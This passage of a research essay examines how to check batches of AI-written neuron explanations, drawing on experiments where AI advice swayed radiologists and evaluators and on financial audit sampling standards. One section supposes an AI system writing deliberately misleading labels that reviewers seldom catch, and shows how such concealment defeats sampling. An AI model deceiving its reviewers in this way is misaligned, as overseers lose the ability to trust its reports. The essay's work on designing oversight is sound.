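| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who read before seeing the AI's answer were slightly less accurate when the AI was right and slightly more accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy and time taken were almost the same. Those who read first still rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work, averaging 2.5 out of 7 against 4.2.

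The study had too few participants for the similar times to show that the two orders take equally long. The standard errors of the medians were 38 and 20 seconds, so the true difference could exceed a minute in either direction. The researchers had expected the first read to slow people down substantially, and suggested that those who saw the AI's answers immediately may have spent longer considering them.

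These results seem hard to reconcile with the first section's assumption that independent-first review takes ten times as long. The difference is probably because the veterinary radiologists had to examine the X-ray and answer the same 33 questions whether or not they saw the AI's answers first. Seeing those answers first spared them little work. A reviewer of neuron labels can skip much more by reading the label, glancing at a few excerpts and clicking "accept".

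AI-first review may therefore save time on labels mostly because reviewers read less of the evidence. An AI-first reviewer who studied all 40 excerpts would save only the time needed to think of a hypothesis, write it down and compare it with the label. Part of the 3.6 minutes per neuron that Choi and colleagues measured was spent on reading that any careful reviewer would have to do. A team comparing the two orders should measure, on its own labels, both the time each order takes and the errors it catches.

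### Written reasons and heatmaps

In Pesapane's study, heatmaps reduced radiologists' errors more than reading the images before seeing the AI's answer did. Heatmaps cut the number of errors by about half whether the AI's answer came before or after the radiologist's own reading, although the study's adjusted analysis suggests a smaller effect. In that analysis, heatmaps multiplied the odds of an error by an estimated 0.56 when the AI came first and 0.61 when it came second. Applied to the error rates without heatmaps, these odds ratios would lower both rates to about 24%, a reduction of around a third. The heatmap readings also seem to have come last, so familiarity with the task may have helped.

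In *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024), experts inspecting manufactured products had a median error rate five times lower with explainable AI than with an AI that gave no explanation.

Written reasons had a less welcome effect in an experiment by researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to assess 48 proposals for improving access to health care, all real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports social ventures. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. A 2025 revision by Lane and Boussioux, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports 3,002 decisions.

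On subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. The pattern was the same for experts and other evaluators.

More agreement did not mean better decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports from the latest version of the study that recommendations without reasons improved decisions, judged against an independent expert panel, while recommendations with reasons did not. Evaluators who read the rationales rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced, and they overruled the AI less often when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to the rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The panel's view is only an approximate standard for subjective questions, and the experiment did not test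 whether recording a sealed judgment before seeing the AI's answer would have helped.

Heatmaps and written rationales may act differently because they leave different amounts of interpretation to the reader. A heatmap points to a place in the image, and the radiologist still has to decide what is there. If the highlighted tissue looks normal, the recommendation loses credibility. A written rationale also supplies the interpretation. When the AI in Xu and colleagues' experiment mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, its rationale was that the two halves of the mole did not match, which sounds like a good reason to a person without medical training.

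The origin of the errors may matter too. Pesapane and colleagues altered the AI's recommendations by hand, and the heatmaps probably still reflected the original ones. A heatmap that doesn't fit the stated category gives the radiologist a clue that would be missing if the AI had made the mistake itself. Heatmaps might therefore offer less protection against an AI's own errors than this study suggests. The clue would also be missing when a language model wrongly recommends rejecting a proposal, because it writes its reasons to fit the rejection.

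Xu and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation by asking members of the public to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles with help from an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they received the AI's help.

| What accompanied the AI's prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
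|---|---|---|
| Only its confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Heatmaps did not protect these participants from the AI's errors, perhaps because a person has to know what a melanoma looks like to notice that a heatmap is highlighting the wrong thing. Written explanations made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, written explanations also produced the largest overall gain in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction with only its confidence. They would therefore score best on a test of average accuracy, even though they make the AI's errors hardest to catch.

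The physicians in the same study resisted wrong advice better, even when it came with a written explanation. But they had a different and harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph, so their training may not be the only reason. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations brought the physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy, but did not make them significantly more accurate than the prediction alone did.

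A neuron label is a written interpretation, so a reviewer who reads it first is more like Lane and colleagues' evaluators than like a radiologist with a heatmap. The nearest equivalent of a heatmap is the set of excerpts with the active words marked, which independent-first reviewers study before they see the label. After they seal their hypothesis, the software could likewise show them the excerpts on which the hypothesis and the label make different predictions, without any written argument for the label.

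## How financial auditors decide how much to check

A large company's accounts can summarise millions of invoices, payments and balances, and an auditor has time to examine only a small share of them. Professional auditing standards cover how to choose that share. An auditor first decides how much error is acceptable and how sure to be that the accounts contain no more than that, then uses those decisions to set the sample size. A team with 10,000 AI-written explanations can make the same two decisions before setting the number to check.

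### Sampling risk and tolerable error

ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, applies in Ireland as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow *AS 2315*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Most other US auditors follow AU-C 530, from the accountants' professional body, the AICPA. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) gives detailed instructions for applying AU-C 530 in audits of federal agencies.

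All three standards define sampling in much the same way. The auditor examines fewer than all the items, gives every item a chance of selection, and uses the results to draw a conclusion about the whole set. Sampling risk is the risk that this conclusion differs from the one a full examination would support. An auditor may accept an account that contains a serious error, or reject one that is sound. The PCAOB treats incorrect acceptance as the greater danger, because an auditor who wrongly rejects an account will ordinarily do more work and discover the mistake.

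Nonsampling risk is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any reason other than an unrepresentative sample. An auditor may examine a false invoice and not notice anything wrong, and a larger sample does not prevent that. For a team checking explanations, sampling risk is the chance that the sampled labels happen to be better than the rest of the batch, while automation bias is a nonsampling risk.

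A misstatement is the difference between a recorded figure and the correct one. Tolerable misstatement is the largest total misstatement that the auditor can accept in the items under test, and it corresponds to the tolerable error rate of a batch of explanations. Expected misstatement is the amount the auditor thinks is there, judging from earlier audits and other tests. The closer the expected amount is to the tolerable amount, the larger the sample must be to tell them apart. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, part of the documentation for an audit program, gives an example with a tolerable misstatement of 3%, an expected misstatement of 1% and 95% confidence, which requires 219 selections. If the auditor expected no misstatement, 100 would be enough.

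### A sample size without a percentage

None of these standards sets a percentage of items to check. IAASA requires a sample large enough to reduce sampling risk to "an acceptably low level" and leaves the level to the auditor's judgment. The PCAOB requires the auditor to consider the tolerable misstatement, the acceptable risk of incorrect acceptance, and the likely size and frequency of misstatements. Both note that the number of items in a large population has almost no effect on the sample size, which agrees with the detection formula in the first section.

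The PCAOB also gives an example for tests of a company's internal controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. If the auditor can tolerate failures in 5% of payments and finds none in a sample of 60, the risk that the true failure rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low. If the sample contains two or more failures, the risk may be too high. The detection formula gives 59 checks for the same case.

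Public bodies sometimes set numerical rules for sample size. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023) sets standard sampling methods for audits of EU regional and social funds. A statistical sample must have at least 30 items, and auditors may cap it at 50 for the better-run programmes. If a population has fewer than 300 items and the auditor uses a non-statistical method, the sample must cover at least 10% of the items.

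A rule of checking 10% of each batch would work badly for explanations. A batch of 10,000 would need 1,000 checks, ten times as many as the plan with a 3% tolerance and no expected errors. A batch of 40 would need only 4, and even if all 4 explanations were correct, half of the batch could plausibly be wrong.

The sampling standards are changing little. IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), from the board that writes the international standards, would revise the standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures, partly because companies and auditors use more technology. ISA 530, the international sampling standard, is not among them, but XRB's *Audit evidence and risk response*, a consultation page from New Zealand's standard setter, mentions matching amendments to related standards. Comments close on December 15, 2026, and IAASB's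 *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final versions for late 2027. The PCAOB's amended paragraph on nonsampling risk also takes effect on December 15, 2026.

### The audit risk model

A sample is rarely an auditor's only evidence. The audit risk model shows how other evidence can reduce the amount of sampling:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Audit risk is the product of these three, the chance that a serious misstatement arises and gets past both the controls and the tests.

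The PCAOB splits detection risk in two, because auditors have two main kinds of test. In an analytical procedure, the auditor compares a recorded figure with a rough prediction. For example, GAO describes an auditor who multiplies an average loan balance of $1 billion by an interest rate of 8%, expects interest of about $80 million, and asks for an explanation when the accounts show $95 million. In a test of details, the auditor examines individual items, usually a sample of them. If AP is the risk that the analytical procedures miss a serious misstatement, the risk the auditor can accept in the test of details is

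TD = audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk × AP)

Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% and assumes the worst about inherent risk, setting it at 1. If the auditor doesn't rely on controls or analytical procedures, the risks that they miss a serious misstatement are also set at 1. TD, the allowable risk that the sample misses one, is then 5%, so the sample has to provide 95% assurance by itself. If controls would catch a serious misstatement half the time, and analytical procedures would catch half of what remains, TD is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.5), or 20%, and the sample only has to provide 80% assurance.

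European rules apply the same reasoning. Under the European Commission's regulation, auditors who rate a programme's management systems as highly reliable may use a sampling confidence level as low as 60%, but they need at least 90% when reliability is low. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* includes a case in which testing transactions provides only 45% assurance, although the overall target is 95%.

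These low figures make sense only alongside the other evidence. The PCAOB warns auditors against borrowing risk levels from other fields, because an audit combines many related tests. For the same reason, a team that copied a 60% confidence level from auditors without an equivalent of the tested systems that auditors rely on would have weak evidence.

### Sampling by the dollar

In a simple random sample, a $5 invoice and a $5 million invoice have the same chance of selection. Monetary unit sampling gives every dollar the same chance instead, so an item's chance grows with its amount. The procedure has four steps:

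1. The auditor calculates the sampling interval, which is the tolerable misstatement divided by a reliability factor.
2. The auditor lists the items and keeps a running total, in which each item takes up a stretch as long as its recorded amount.
3. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first interval and marks that dollar, then marks one dollar per interval from there to the end.
4. The auditor examines every item that contains a marked dollar.

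With an interval of $300,000, a $1,000 item has a 1 in 300 chance of selection. A $500,000 item is larger than the interval, so the auditor always examines it. IAASA tells auditors who select at regular intervals to make sure that the interval does not match a pattern in the list. Shuffling the list first avoids such a match.

The reliability factor is the average number of errors the sample would contain if the misstatement were exactly at the tolerable limit. If the auditor expects no errors, it equals −ln(1 − C), where C is the assurance. This gives 1.61 for 80% assurance and 3.0 for 95%, which is the 3 in the 3/n rule for samples with no errors.

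When the auditor finds an error, how it is projected depends on the size of the item. GAO gives two examples with the $300,000 interval. A $50,000 misstatement in a $500,000 item counts as $50,000, because the auditor examined every item of that size. A $100 misstatement in a $1,000 item is a 10% error, and because the item represents a whole interval, the projected error is 10% of $300,000, or $30,000. The total projected misstatement is $80,000.

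That figure is only the best estimate. The auditor adds an allowance for sampling risk to get an upper limit, and normally accepts the population if that limit is below the tolerable misstatement. Even if the sample has no errors, the upper limit is above zero and equals the reliability factor multiplied by the interval.

GAO recommends monetary unit sampling only when the auditor knows the amount of each item, is looking mainly for overstatement, and expects little misstatement in total. The error in an item also must not exceed the amount the auditor used to select it. GAO's own auditors use the method when they expect misstatements in at most 10% of the sampling units, and switch to another method when they expect them in more than 30%.

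### Ten thousand explanations by weight

Suppose the 10,000 explanations support a conclusion about why an AI model refuses some requests. The conclusion depends heavily on a few of them, and thousands hardly matter. The team divides 1,000,000 points among the explanations according to how much the conclusion depends on each.

Dividing a tolerable error of 3%, or 30,000 points, by a reliability factor of 3.0 gives an interval of 10,000 points. The running total therefore contains 100 marks.

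| Explanations | Points each | Total points | Chance of selection | Expected reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 central | 13,000 | 130,000 | 100% | 10 |
| 490 supporting | 1,000 | 490,000 | 10% | 49 |
| 9,500 minor | 40 | 380,000 | 0.4% | 38 |
| Total | | 1,000,000 | | 97 |

The number of reviews is slightly below 100 because two marks sometimes fall on the same central explanation. At the 7.5 minutes per review estimated earlier, they take about 12 hours. A simple random sample of 97 would have only about a 9% chance of including even one of the ten central explanations.

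If the reviewers find no errors, the team can say with 95% confidence that the wrong explanations carry no more than 3% of the points, or 30,000. A batch within that limit could still contain 30 wrong supporting explanations or 750 wrong minor ones. This is reasonable for a team that cares only about the conclusion, but it would be a poor basis for publishing all 10,000 labels in a database where users might look up any of them.

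### One error in the sample

Suppose a reviewer finds one minor explanation that is completely wrong. It carries only 40 points but represents an interval of 10,000, so the projected error is 1% of the total. The reliability factor rises from 3.0 to about 4.75, which raises the upper limit to 4.75%. The batch fails because this limit exceeds the tolerable 3%, even though the best estimate of the error is only 1%.

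| Complete errors found | Reliability factor at 95% | Upper limit with 100 selections | Selections needed for an upper limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00% | 100 |
| 1 | 4.75 | 4.75% | 159 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.30% | 210 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 7.75% | 259 |

An AICPA table reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* shows the same pattern for tests of controls. With one failure, the upper limit is 3.2% for a sample of 150 and 2.4% for a sample of 200.

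The batch fails even if the error is only partial. If the label is half wrong, the usual calculation adds half of the increase from 3.0 to 4.75, and the upper limit is about 3.9%. A plan for 100 selections allows no errors, because the upper limit for a clean sample already equals the tolerance.

Reviewing another 59 explanations after finding one error, and accepting the batch if they are all correct, weakens the guarantee somewhat. If the true error is exactly 3%, the first 100 selections contain no errors about 5% of the time. They contain exactly one error about 15% of the time, and the next 59 are then all correct in about 17% of those cases, which adds another 2.5 percentage points. The team would therefore accept such a batch about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. It can keep the combined risk at 5% by fixing the rule for a second round in advance and choosing sample sizes to match.

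It may be better to plan for errors from the start. If 1% of the weight is wrong, the batch fails about 63% of the time under the plan for 100 selections. The plan for 219 selections in HighBond's example allows up to two complete errors, and the batch fails about 37% of the time. The larger sample reduces false alarms but takes about 27 hours to review, around 15 more than the smaller one.

Auditors must also investigate the cause of each error. IAASA notes that errors often share a feature, such as a location or a period, and that the auditor may then examine every item with that feature. Similarly, if a wrong label came from a prompt that showed the AI only the strongest activations, every label written with that prompt is worth rechecking. Auditors need strong evidence to dismiss an error as a one-off. IAASA expects this to be "extremely rare", and GAO requires the audit director's approval.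 Review teams would benefit from a similar rule, because it is easy to find a reason to treat an embarrassing label as an exception.

### Relying on an automated score

Auditors can use smaller samples when they have tested a company's controls. The nearest equivalent for explanations is an automated score used to reject labels that predict poorly. The table applies the audit risk model to the example, with an audit risk of 5%, an inherent risk of 1 and a tolerable error of 3%.

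| Control risk | Risk that other tests miss the problem | Assurance needed from the sample | Selections if no errors are expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 95% | 100 |
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 77 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 54 |
| 25% | 100% | 80% | 54 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 24 |

If the control risk is 25%, a team that relies only on the score can cut its sample from 100 to 54, which saves almost 6 hours per batch.

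To justify the reduction, the team would have to test the score on explanations that independent-first review and adjudication have already shown to be right or wrong. It should set the passing score before the test. For 95% confidence that the score rejects at least 75% of wrong labels, the detection formula gives a minimum of 11 wrong labels, all of which the score must reject. If the score accepts one, the team needs 18. When 5% of labels are wrong, finding 11 wrong ones takes about 220 independent reviews, or more than 27 hours. The reduction saves that much review time only after about five batches.

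The important errors are labels that are nearly right, and the team has to find those in real batches. The team could save time by creating wrong labels, for instance by swapping labels between features, but a swapped label usually has nothing to do with its new feature, so it would score poorly on almost any measure. Chen's shuffled labels had a correlation close to zero.

Even a score that passes this test does not necessarily give a control risk of 25%. Auditors apply control risk to a serious misstatement in the account, while the test measures the chance that one wrong label gets through. Suppose that all labels have equal weight and that scoring removes three quarters of the wrong labels and none of the correct ones. If 10% of the labels are wrong at the start, 2.7% of the remaining labels are wrong, which is within the tolerable 3%. If 20% are wrong at the start, 5.9% of the remaining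 labels are wrong, which is above the limit. To estimate control risk, the team would need a record of how often poor batches still exceeded the limit after scoring.

Multiplying the risks in the model is also valid only if the score and the reviewers make different mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on only the strongest activations. The score adds even less as a check when the AI system has already used it to choose among candidate labels. Choi and colleagues' system kept the highest-scoring of 25 labels for each neuron, so any wrong label that remains is one the score did not filter out.

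A result for one version of the scoring model may not hold for the next. The PCAOB advises auditors to select items for control tests using a method that can draw from the whole period under audit. Likewise, a team should test the score again when it changes the scoring model, the prompts or the AI that writes the labels.

Automated scores do not merit much reliance, given the weaknesses that Huang and colleagues and Chen found in them. It would be prudent to assume a control risk of 100% and keep the full sample. Even without a formal test of the score, the team can use it to discard low-scoring labels before drawing its 100 selections from the rest. If the score works, the remaining batch will be better and more likely to pass, and the sample gives 95% assurance either way.

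### Weights without a currency

The points in the example are only the team's opinion, unlike the dollars in an account, which add up to its total no matter who counts them. Two researchers could easily disagree about whether an explanation deserves 40 points or 1,000. GAO does not allow monetary unit sampling when the auditor doesn't know the amounts of individual items.

Importance may not be additive either. Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of five explanations and fails if any of them is wrong. The entire conclusion depends on each one, but they can't all get 100% of the points. A wrong explanation with few points can then do far more damage than its points reflect, which breaks GAO's condition that an item's error must not exceed its amount. One solution is to check every such explanation instead of sampling them. The PCAOB tells auditors to do this with any item for which they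 can't justify accepting sampling risk.

A low weight can result from a wrong label. If the AI describes an important feature as responding to punctuation, the team may give it 40 points and a 0.4% chance of review. Auditors have a similar difficulty with understatement. The PCAOB notes that an auditor cannot find missing items by sampling the recorded ones, and has to start from another source, such as shipping records for sales that the company never entered. For explanations, the team can use the network as the other source, and set weights from a feature's measured effect on the model's output before anyone reads its label. It can also sample features that the conclusion never mentions.

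If the team cannot defend any set of weights, it can sample explanations with equal probability. When amounts are missing, GAO suggests a sample at least 25% larger than monetary unit sampling would need, which would be at least 125 explanations in this example. The 25% is a rough allowance. The result would put an upper limit on the share of explanations that are wrong, but it would not show how much those errors matter.

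### Disputed and concealed errors

An auditor can compare a recorded amount with an invoice, a bank statement or a customer's reply, but reviewers have no comparable record for checking an explanation. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a label as broad as "the word 'stop'" in the earlier example is wrong or only imprecise. The monetary method counts a half-wrong item as half an error, so the team needs a written rule for converting such cases into a percentage of error.

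When an auditor cannot carry out a planned test or a suitable alternative on an item, for example because a document is missing, IAASA requires the auditor to count that item as an error. If reviewers of explanations followed the same rule, every unresolved disagreement would count as an error. With a tolerance of 3% and 100 selections, a single one would fail the batch. The rule may be too harsh for labels, but it removes the temptation to drop difficult items from the sample.

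Reviewers' mistakes are also a bigger problem here than in financial auditing. In its illustration of the risk model, the PCAOB assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible because firms supervise their staff and control the quality of their work. The mammography experiments give little reason to assume this for people judging AI output. If reviewers recognise 80% of wrong explanations, a sample in which they find no errors must include 125 explanations instead of 100 to give the same assurance.

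Deliberate concealment could raise that number much further. Random selection still works against a dishonest company if the company cannot predict the sample, even if it spreads the errors over many small items. In the example, if the wrong explanations total 30,000 points, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one, whether the points belong to 30 supporting explanations or 750 minor ones. But a company can also make false items look genuine, for example with forged invoices. If an AI system wrote misleading labels that reviewers recognised only 10% of the time, they would need a clean sample of 1,000 selections, and if they never recognised the labels as misleading, even a full review would find nothing.

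One proven case of concealment also affects how the other results should be interpreted. IAASA warns that intentional misstatements may indicate fraud, and the PCAOB says that discovering fraud ordinarily calls for broader consideration than discovering an error. A team that found a deliberately misleading explanation should therefore do more than add 10,000 points to its projection, because it would have reason to doubt the evidence behind the labels it had accepted, especially if the same AI system had selected the excerpts.

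### Small samples and full coverage

Auditors sometimes check too little. They may choose a sample size by judgment instead of a formula, but both the PCAOB and AU-C 530, as GAO cites it, expect the size to be comparable with that of a well-designed statistical sample. Fieldguide, a company that sells audit software, writes that PCAOB inspectors criticize unsupported reliance on controls and poor selection, not arithmetic, though it gives no error counts. A team reviewing explanations could easily make the same kind of mistake. If it cut its sample to 54 because of a score that didn't work, it would have a 20% chance of accepting a batch with a 3% error rate, while believing that the chance was 5%.

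Auditors still need samples, even though software now lets them scan every transaction. GAO describes a scan of a vehicle list that found a car recorded at $600,000 instead of $6,000 because someone had misplaced the decimal point. Scans are good at finding strange items like this, but a false payment of an ordinary amount to an ordinary supplier would look normal, and the auditor would have to examine the documents to discover it. Fieldguide similarly distinguishes between scanning everything and being able to draw conclusions about items that nobody examined.

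Auditing bodies are still working out how to control the quality of newer tools. The IAASB published the first of four guides on AI-enabled audit tools in November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News* (2026).

Explanation pipelines can already score every label they write. A scan could also flag labels that mention words absent from the excerpts or that are shared by hundreds of features. The team should review the flagged labels, but it cannot use the results to estimate the error rate of the whole batch. Under GAO's rule, when an auditor picks items because they look suspicious, the findings apply only to those items. If 20 of 50 flagged labels are wrong, the team has 20 labels to correct and still needs a random sample to estimate the error rate among the other 9,950.

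## When auditors work out their own figure first

After choosing which items to examine, an auditor can either start from the company's figure and look for evidence for or against it, or work out a figure from other evidence and compare it with the company's. The second method is slower, and auditors use it for only part of the work.

### Estimates that nobody can look up

Some figures in a company's accounts are predictions. Suppose customers owe a company $10 million, and the company estimates that it will never collect 2%, or $200,000. PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the US standard on accounting estimates, gives the auditor three ways to test this figure. The auditor can examine the company's process, including its reasons for assuming 2%. The auditor can develop an independent expectation, perhaps using loss records from similar companies to arrive at 3% to 4%, or $300,000 to $400,000. Or the auditor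 can look at later events, such as which customers paid in the following months. ISA 540, the international standard, allows the same three approaches.

Auditors develop an independent expectation using their own methods, data or assumptions, but nobody has to hide the company's estimate from them. The PCAOB tells them to take the company's process and main assumptions into account so that they do not overlook a relevant factor. This leaves room for anchoring, and *Audit Focus*, a 2025 PCAOB staff note, warns that auditors may anchor on management's estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them.

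Working out their own figure takes auditors time, because they need a reasonable basis for each of their assumptions and may have to bring in a specialist. A wide range also weakens the comparison. If the auditor's range ran from 1% to 5%, it would be hard to object to the company's 2%. The PCAOB therefore requires that a range contain only reasonable outcomes that the evidence supports. A reviewer's sealed hypothesis can also be too broad, since "something about time" would match many different labels.

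The PCAOB does not limit independent expectations to particular estimates. It asks for more evidence as risk rises, and it expects auditors to choose their approach in light of what they have learned about the company's process. That choice matters most when the process has left something out. *How Do Auditors Address Control Deficiencies that Bias Accounting Estimates?* describes an experiment with senior auditors from the four largest accounting firms. A weakness in the company's controls had caused it to omit critical inputs, so the auditors needed other tests that could reveal the omission. A third of them mistakenly tested the biased process more. A team reviewing an AI's labels would make the same mistake if it knew that the AI had seen only the excerpts with the strongest activations, and responded by checking more labels against those same excerpts.

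### Predicting before comparing

An analytical procedure, such as GAO's check on recorded interest, always requires the auditor to form an expectation. ISA 520 sets this requirement internationally. *When Judgment Counts* (Bell and Wright, 1997) reports that US standard-setters specified expectations "developed by the auditor" because research suggested that unaudited balances could unduly influence auditors. The auditor can usually see the recorded figure, so avoiding its influence depends on the auditor's discipline. A rough expectation takes little work, but it needs reliable data and will reveal only large discrepancies.

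Working out a figure first matters most when the accounts look normal but should not. If a company has lost its biggest customer, its sales should have fallen. An auditor who starts from the recorded sales and sees the same total as last year may find nothing to investigate.

Bell and Wright give similar advice about explanations, recommending that auditors think of plausible causes for an unexpected change in a figure before asking management for one. A plausible but wrong answer from management can stop auditors from considering other causes or lead them to spend hours testing it. This is the closest practice in auditing to independent-first review of an AI's explanation.

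The research behind this advice goes back to at least 1982, when Kinney and Uecker reported an experiment with audit seniors, experienced staff below the rank of manager. The seniors judged what an account balance should be and, in a separate task, drew conclusions from samples used to test a company's controls. Their judgments in both tasks showed signs of anchoring. The study suggested value in forming expectations without considering the recorded balances. An AICPA task force used the results on samples when it wrote an earlier US sampling standard.

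Biggs and Wild (1985), in *An Investigation of Auditor Judgment in Analytical Review*, varied whether auditors saw the company's unaudited figures and how much audited information they had. Auditors' expectations leaned towards the unaudited figures, but less when they had more audited information. More evidence might likewise reduce the influence of an AI's label, even on a reviewer who reads the label first.

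Auditors may not notice that management's judgment is influencing their own. In *Reducing Management's Influence on Auditors' Judgments* (Earley, Hoffman and Joe, 2008), auditors assessed the severity of problems in a company's internal controls. Knowing how management had classified a problem shifted their assessments, and the experiment's design let the researchers conclude that the shift was unintentional, so telling reviewers to ignore an AI's label probably won't be enough. The influence was weaker when auditors had to evaluate and document how likely the problem was to affect the accounts and how large the effect could be. Reviewers who see the AI's label first could similarly record which excerpts it doesn't explain. That would take less time than a full independent review, but it may not work as well.

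A later experiment gives less support to having auditors work on their own first. Green (2004), in *Impact of the timing of receipt of an inherited explanation*, gave auditors an explanation for an unexpected change in the accounts either before or after they had thought of their own. The order affected their early ideas but made no significant difference to the evidence they looked for or the cause they finally chose. Auditors who never received the explanation were significantly less likely to choose the cause it gave, although Green did not find that they were right more often. The first read in Pesapane's mammography study similarly did little to protect the final answer.

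Reviewers who form their own view first could also become attached to it. Joseph, Heiman-Hoffman and Moser (1995), in *The Impact of an Auditor's Initial Hypothesis on Subsequent Performance*, proposed that an auditor's first hypothesis would interfere with switching to a different one. So it seems sensible for someone other than the reviewer to settle a disagreement with the AI.

### Forms and count sheets with a blank space

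Auditors can also check an amount in a company's accounts by writing to a customer or bank, which is called a confirmation. PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to financial years ending on or after June 15, 2025, describes three kinds of request. A pre-filled request states the balance and asks whether the recipient agrees. A blank form leaves the balance for the recipient to fill in. A negative request states the balance and asks for a reply only if it is wrong.

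The blank form hides the company's figure from the customer, who has separate records, but the auditor knows the figure throughout. The PCAOB says blank forms may give more reliable evidence but may bring fewer replies, because they take more effort to complete. For each missing reply, the auditor has to do other work, such as examining shipping documents or later payments. ISA 505, the international standard on confirmations, describes the same trade-off. Neither the PCAOB nor ISA 505 requires auditors to use the blank form.

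The PCAOB is stricter about negative requests, which auditors may not use as their only evidence. It suggests using them alongside other tests for large groups of small, similar items where risk is low and the auditor expects few errors. The auditor must also send every request and receive every reply directly, so the company has little chance to alter an answer. The software that stores a reviewer's sealed judgment serves the same purpose.

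Blind stock counts use a similar idea. The counter's sheet lists the items but not the recorded quantities, and someone else later compares the results with the records. The counter cannot copy the recorded number to save effort or conceal missing goods. Blind counts require more recounting, because a person who counts 408 boxes cannot see that the records show 480. They are most useful when the counters also handle the goods and might have a loss to hide. There seems to be little published evidence on how many more errors blind counts catch, but researchers have tested confirmation forms on real customers.

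### How customers responded to wrong balances

In 1974 a clothing store in Stillwater, Oklahoma, allowed a researcher to send its customers wrong balances in requests that appeared to come from an ordinary audit. *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable* (Yeary, 1975) reports the replies.

| Form | Number sent | Customer gave or confirmed the right balance | Customer gave or confirmed a wrong balance | No usable reply |
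|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled with the right balance | 70 | 57 | 0 | 13 |
| Pre-filled with a wrong balance | 136 | 63 | 42 | 31 |
| Blank | 70 | 38 | 8 | 24 |

Among customers who replied to a pre-filled form, 40% agreed with it when it was wrong and all agreed when it was correct. Agreement with a correct form is therefore weak evidence that a customer checked it carefully. AI-first reviewers who approve nearly every label in a mostly correct batch could be just as careless, and nobody could tell from their approvals alone.

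Customers missed smaller errors more often. When the printed balance was off by 5%, 27 of the 53 customers who replied accepted it, compared with 15 of 52 when it was off by 20%. Negative requests, which ask customers to reply only if they disagree, had the worst results. Only 26 of the 136 customers who received a negative request with a wrong balance reported the right balance. A review tool that asks people to flag bad labels and treats the rest as approved also counts silence as agreement.

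Blank forms gave customers no wrong balance to accept, but they created more work. About a third of the customers who received them sent no usable reply, and another 11% gave a wrong balance. Yeary recommends pre-filled forms when a company's controls are satisfactory and the auditor has no reason to expect significant errors, and blank forms when controls are weak or the auditor suspects errors.

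The table below shows why the expected error rate matters. It applies the store's reply rates to 1,000 accounts, assuming that the auditor follows up every missing reply and disagreement, that each follow-up finds the correct balance, and that a customer's mistaken figure never matches a wrong balance in the books.

| Share of balances that are wrong | Wrong balances accepted on pre-filled forms | Follow-ups with pre-filled forms | Follow-ups with blank forms | Extra follow-ups for each extra error found |
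|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 191 | 463 | 88 |
| 5% | 15 | 211 | 484 | 18 |
| 20% | 62 | 287 | 566 | 4.5 |

Blank forms add about 275 follow-ups whatever the error rate, but the number of extra errors they find rises in proportion to it.

### Matches and mismatches

Members of a university credit union were even less careful with pre-filled forms. Warren (1973), in *Selection Among Alternative Confirmation Forms*, found that only 29% of those who replied to a pre-filled form showing a wrong balance reported the error. When the balance was right, 95% of replies to pre-filled forms agreed with it, compared with 47% of replies to blank forms. Warren assumed that a blank form would always expose a wrong balance, because the member never sees that balance.

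These figures show how much an auditor learns from each kind of reply. Suppose that 5% of all balances are wrong:

| Reply | Chance that the balance is wrong |
|---|---|
| Customer agrees with a pre-filled balance | 3.8% |
| Customer disputes a pre-filled balance | 23% |
| Customer's figure on a blank form matches the books | About 0% |
| Customer's figure on a blank form differs from the books | 9% |

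A match on a blank form almost rules out an error, whereas agreement with a pre-filled balance barely lowers the chance of one. But a mismatch on a blank form is a weaker warning than a dispute over a pre-filled balance, because many people fill in blank forms incorrectly.

Warren therefore could not show that either form was more informative for every auditor. The better choice depends on how common errors are and how much it costs to miss one. Of the three forms, negative requests were the least informative and the cheapest, and blank forms were the most expensive.

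If a reviewer seals a hypothesis before seeing an AI-written label and the two match, that match should count for much more than approval from a reviewer who saw the label first, unless the hypothesis and the label share the same mistake. If a reviewer who saw the label first rejects it, the team should take that seriously, because the reviewer did so despite the label's influence.

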